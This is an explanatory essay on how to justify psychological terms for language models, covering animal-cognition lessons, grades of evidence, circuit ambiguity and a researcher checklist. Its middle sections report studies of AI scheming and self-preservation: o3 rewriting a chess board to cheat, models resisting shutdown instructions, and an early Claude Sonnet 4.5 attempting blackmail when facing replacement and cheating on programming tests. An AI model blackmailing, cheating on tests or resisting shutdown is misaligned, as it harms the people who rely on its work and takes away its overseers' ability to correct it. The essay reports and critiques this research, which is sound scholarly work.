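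A model's defenders might use such explanations to excuse any failure, which is the Duhem–Quine problem again. They can guard against this by removing the supposed obstacle and repeating the test. For instance, Webb and colleagues argue that models fail at letter analogies in a scrambled alphabet because they are bad at counting positions. If so, the models should succeed when they can use a program to count.

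Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of anthropocentrism mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's success because it uses a different method from people. A model that uses an unfamiliar method to add any pair of numbers can add, whereas a model that has only memorised a list of sums cannot, because it will fail on sums outside the list. We can tell them apart by testing them on new sums, rather than by comparing their methods with a person's. Similarly, if we define working memory as something that only biological neurons can implement, no transformer could have it, and no experiment would be relevant.

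### Lessons from research on animals

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned from the result, but someone who saw only the finished performance might have thought that it understood latches. In 1894, Morgan proposed that we should never explain an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one can explain it. Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon.

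Critics object that there is no agreed scale from lower to higher. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that different kinds of simplicity can also conflict. To assume as few mental processes as possible, we should explain a chimpanzee's behaviour by learned associations alone. To assume as few evolutionary changes as possible, we might instead credit it with human-like causal learning, because chimpanzees and people are close relatives. Morgan himself warned that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, Andrews and Huss argue that sceptics must justify treating the absence of an ability as the default.

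A narrower version of the canon is easier to defend. It requires researchers to rule out a simple process first if they already have good evidence that the animal has it. This version suits language models well because they all learn to continue patterns in text. Researchers should therefore check whether pattern continuation explains a result before they infer a more specific ability. In the N-back task, pattern continuation explained part of Gemma 2 27B's decline, because the model imitated its own early mistakes. The argument from evolution doesn't apply to models, since they share no ancestor with people.

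*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that comparative psychology benefits most when researchers with opposite biases compete, so individuals may follow their own hunches. ("Anthropectomy" means wrongly denying human traits to animals.) This competition can only work if both sides publish tests whose results could support the other side.

Experimenters can also influence the results without realising it. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, but he was responding to unwitting cues from his trainer. One control is to have someone who doesn't know the answer ask the question. For a language model, the cue could be in the prompt. If every solved example in an N-back prompt ended with a match, a model might report a match on the last letter without comparing any letters. Ending some examples with a non-match would remove that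 cue.

Summerfield and colleagues describe how such cues misled researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers recorded impressive moments like this but did not work out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would become an interpreter, but when he recorded every interaction, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs. Nim's best-known "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange, 16 signs long, which he could have produced by signing almost at random until he got one.

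Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with people's. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers instructed them to. This shows that models can hide knowledge, but they may simply have been following instructions. Another study counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, although they could have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that o3 tried to cheat, as it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

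They also suggest a control for studies in which a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut itself down. A model that sometimes keeps working may appear to be protecting itself. Researchers could also give it two harmless instructions that conflict just as much, for example about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent, the conflict alone could explain its behaviour.

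Summerfield and colleagues, writing in July 2025, do not deny that models may scheme. They also concede that models, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly, so waiting for every possible control could make a study much less useful.

### Why use psychological words at all?

Psychological terms can suggest predictions that researchers would not get from describing only a model's inputs, activations and outputs, although such a description would avoid anthropomorphism. The primatologist Frans de Waal recommends using our experience of being human to form hypotheses about animals, then testing those hypotheses. Ibrahim and Cheng criticise the field's reliance on human comparisons but credit these comparisons with helping to inspire chain-of-thought prompting.

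Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) makes a stronger case, based on experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the activation pattern for each one. They then tested these patterns on other text. For example, when a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the pattern for "calm" grew weaker as the dose became more dangerous.

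The researchers tested whether the patterns affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a pattern to its activations or subtracting it. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 22% of trials where another AI system was about to replace it. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised this rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. The "desperate" pattern also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes without signs of emotion in its written reasoning.

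The word "desperate" is useful because it helps us predict the model's behavior. Desperate people are more likely to break rules, and the same turned out to be true of the model. The word would also help a developer decide which activations to monitor. Anthropic draws no conclusion about whether the model feels anything, and suggests that the model may have learned these patterns by predicting how people and fictional characters behave.

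However, the word "desperate" also suggests a lasting mood, whereas these patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text at that point. If the model writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions. "A representation of desperation made blackmail more likely" is therefore a better description than "the model was desperate".

### Five grades of evidence

The table ranks types of evidence from weakest to strongest and gives the wording each type supports. The examples come from experiments on memory and feature binding.

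| Evidence | Example | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores | GPT-3.5 Turbo and people both get much worse at 3-back | "The model's scores fall as N grows, as people's do." |
| Similar error patterns | Models and people both report false matches on lures | "The model tends to accept repeats at the wrong distance, as people do." |
| A matching internal process | On most missed matches, attention is on the right letter | "The model's activations are consistent with interference." |
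| A causal intervention | Suppressing the content of other letters raises $d'$ | "Content from other letters causes some of the model's errors." |
| A new prediction confirmed | Vision-language models make more errors when objects share features in confusable ways | "The model has a binding problem, as this theory defines it, in scenes of this kind." |

Similar scores are the weakest evidence because many different processes can produce them. Error patterns rule out more of those processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Alex Taylor and colleagues to replace "success testing", which asks whether an animal can do a task, with "signature testing", which also looks at its errors, limits and biases. A theory then has to explain the whole pattern of performance, including the extra errors that models make on lures.

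Evidence of a matching internal process shows that the model could work as the theory describes. It does not show that the process affects the answer, since a probe can find information the model doesn't use. An intervention can show an effect on the answer, but only for what the researchers changed. For example, suppressing letters showed that their content does harm, but not that the model has a limited store.

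A new prediction is the strongest evidence when the rival account predicts something else. Campbell and colleagues' prediction about shared features met this condition. If every rival makes the same new prediction, it is much weaker evidence, and can be weaker than a good intervention.

Some psychological terms require a particular kind of evidence. Summerfield and colleagues point out that deception requires an agent to mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate view of the truth. A false answer alone does not establish deception, because the model might just be wrong. Researchers would also need evidence that the model represented the correct answer when it gave the false one.

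### When many mechanisms fit the same network

Even a successful intervention may not identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a tiny network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several algorithms for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "A without B" and "B without A" separately, and outputs 1 if either is true. Both always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

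Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that they could test every possible circuit (a part of the network that connects inputs to the output). They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit that fitted the activations.

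A neuron's activations can fit two interpretations equally well. As a simplified example, suppose a neuron has inputs A and B, and its activation is 0 when neither is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and "A and B" if we set the threshold at 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could carry out each algorithm's steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm. An explanation can therefore pass an intervention test perfectly without ruling out an incompatible one.

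Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions made no further significant difference. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can list every circuit in a large network. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why.

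When more than one explanation fits the evidence, one response is to accept any that predicts the network's behaviour and helps us control it. Another is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. For psychological terms, it is sensible to claim only what the remaining explanations have in common. Gong's finding that other letters interfere with the decision meets this standard, because it holds whichever of the many compatible algorithms is correct. The claim that a model keeps a running list of the last three letters is riskier, because it is false if the model looks letters up by position instead.

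### A checklist for researchers

1. Check that the model understands the task. A confused volunteer may ask for help, but Hu and Lewis note that language models are often less willing than people to express uncertainty. Scoring the answers by other rules can reveal a misunderstanding.
2. Name a rival account, and find a test on which it predicts a different result. Otherwise a successful prediction may support both accounts equally.
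3. Measure the construct independently. If a low N-back score is the only evidence that a model has a small memory store, the store cannot also explain the score.
4. Include control interventions. Damaging any part of a model might make it worse at a task, so researchers should compare the change they care about with an equally large change elsewhere.
5. Test several models. Hu and Lewis found an attention head in Qwen 2 72B that, in one trial, gave the correct earlier letter 72% of its attention on average. In Llama 3.1 70B, which did better on the task, the highest figure for any head was under 9%. An account based on Qwen alone might not have applied to Llama.
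6. Register the predictions and the analysis in advance. This stops researchers from choosing a threshold or a definition that suits the results. When 270 psychologists repeated 100 published studies, they clearly reproduced only 38% of the original results, and flexible analysis is one possible reason.
7. Publish failures. If 20 teams test a false claim and each has a 5% chance of a positive result, we should expect one positive result. If only that team publishes, the claim will look well supported. In a survey of 210 researchers who study animal cognition, the median respondent expected to publish 80% of their studies, and some said they had left studies unpublished because the results were negative or uninteresting.

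Few studies will meet all seven conditions, especially when models change every few months. A study that misses some can still be worth publishing if it makes a narrower claim.

### Rewriting "the model has a working-memory capacity of three"

This sentence summarises what Gong and colleagues concluded about GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024. Their conclusion does badly on the first item of the checklist because their basic prompt had no worked examples. Even when Hu and Lewis added a solved sequence, the model's answers tended to drift towards a different task. That drift could also explain the low scores, without a store of three items.

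The number three also lacks independent support. It depends on the chosen threshold, and no other memory test gave the same figure. Other models did poorly on 3-back but could repeat 50 digits, which suggests that N-back scores are a poor measure of how much a model can hold in memory. Outside researchers also could not test the claim by changing GPT-3.5 Turbo's activations, because OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

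"The model" is also too vague, since the figure doesn't apply to language models in general. Llama 3.1 70B still named the right letter more than half the time on the 10-back task.

The evidence about GPT-3.5 Turbo is of the lowest grade, similar scores, and it supports this sentence:

> When the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's sensitivity on the N-back task fell to about 1 at 3-back.

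Gong's later experiments on other models included causal interventions, so they support a claim about the cause:

In 15 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, performance on the N-back task fell as N grew, and interference from other letters caused some of the errors.

Both sentences leave out "working memory" and "capacity". To justify using those terms, researchers would need to find a similar limit on several tests with different formats, after checking that the model could follow the instructions for each one. They would then need to use that limit to predict how many items the model could handle on a new test, and the prediction would have to differ from what we would expect from interference alone.
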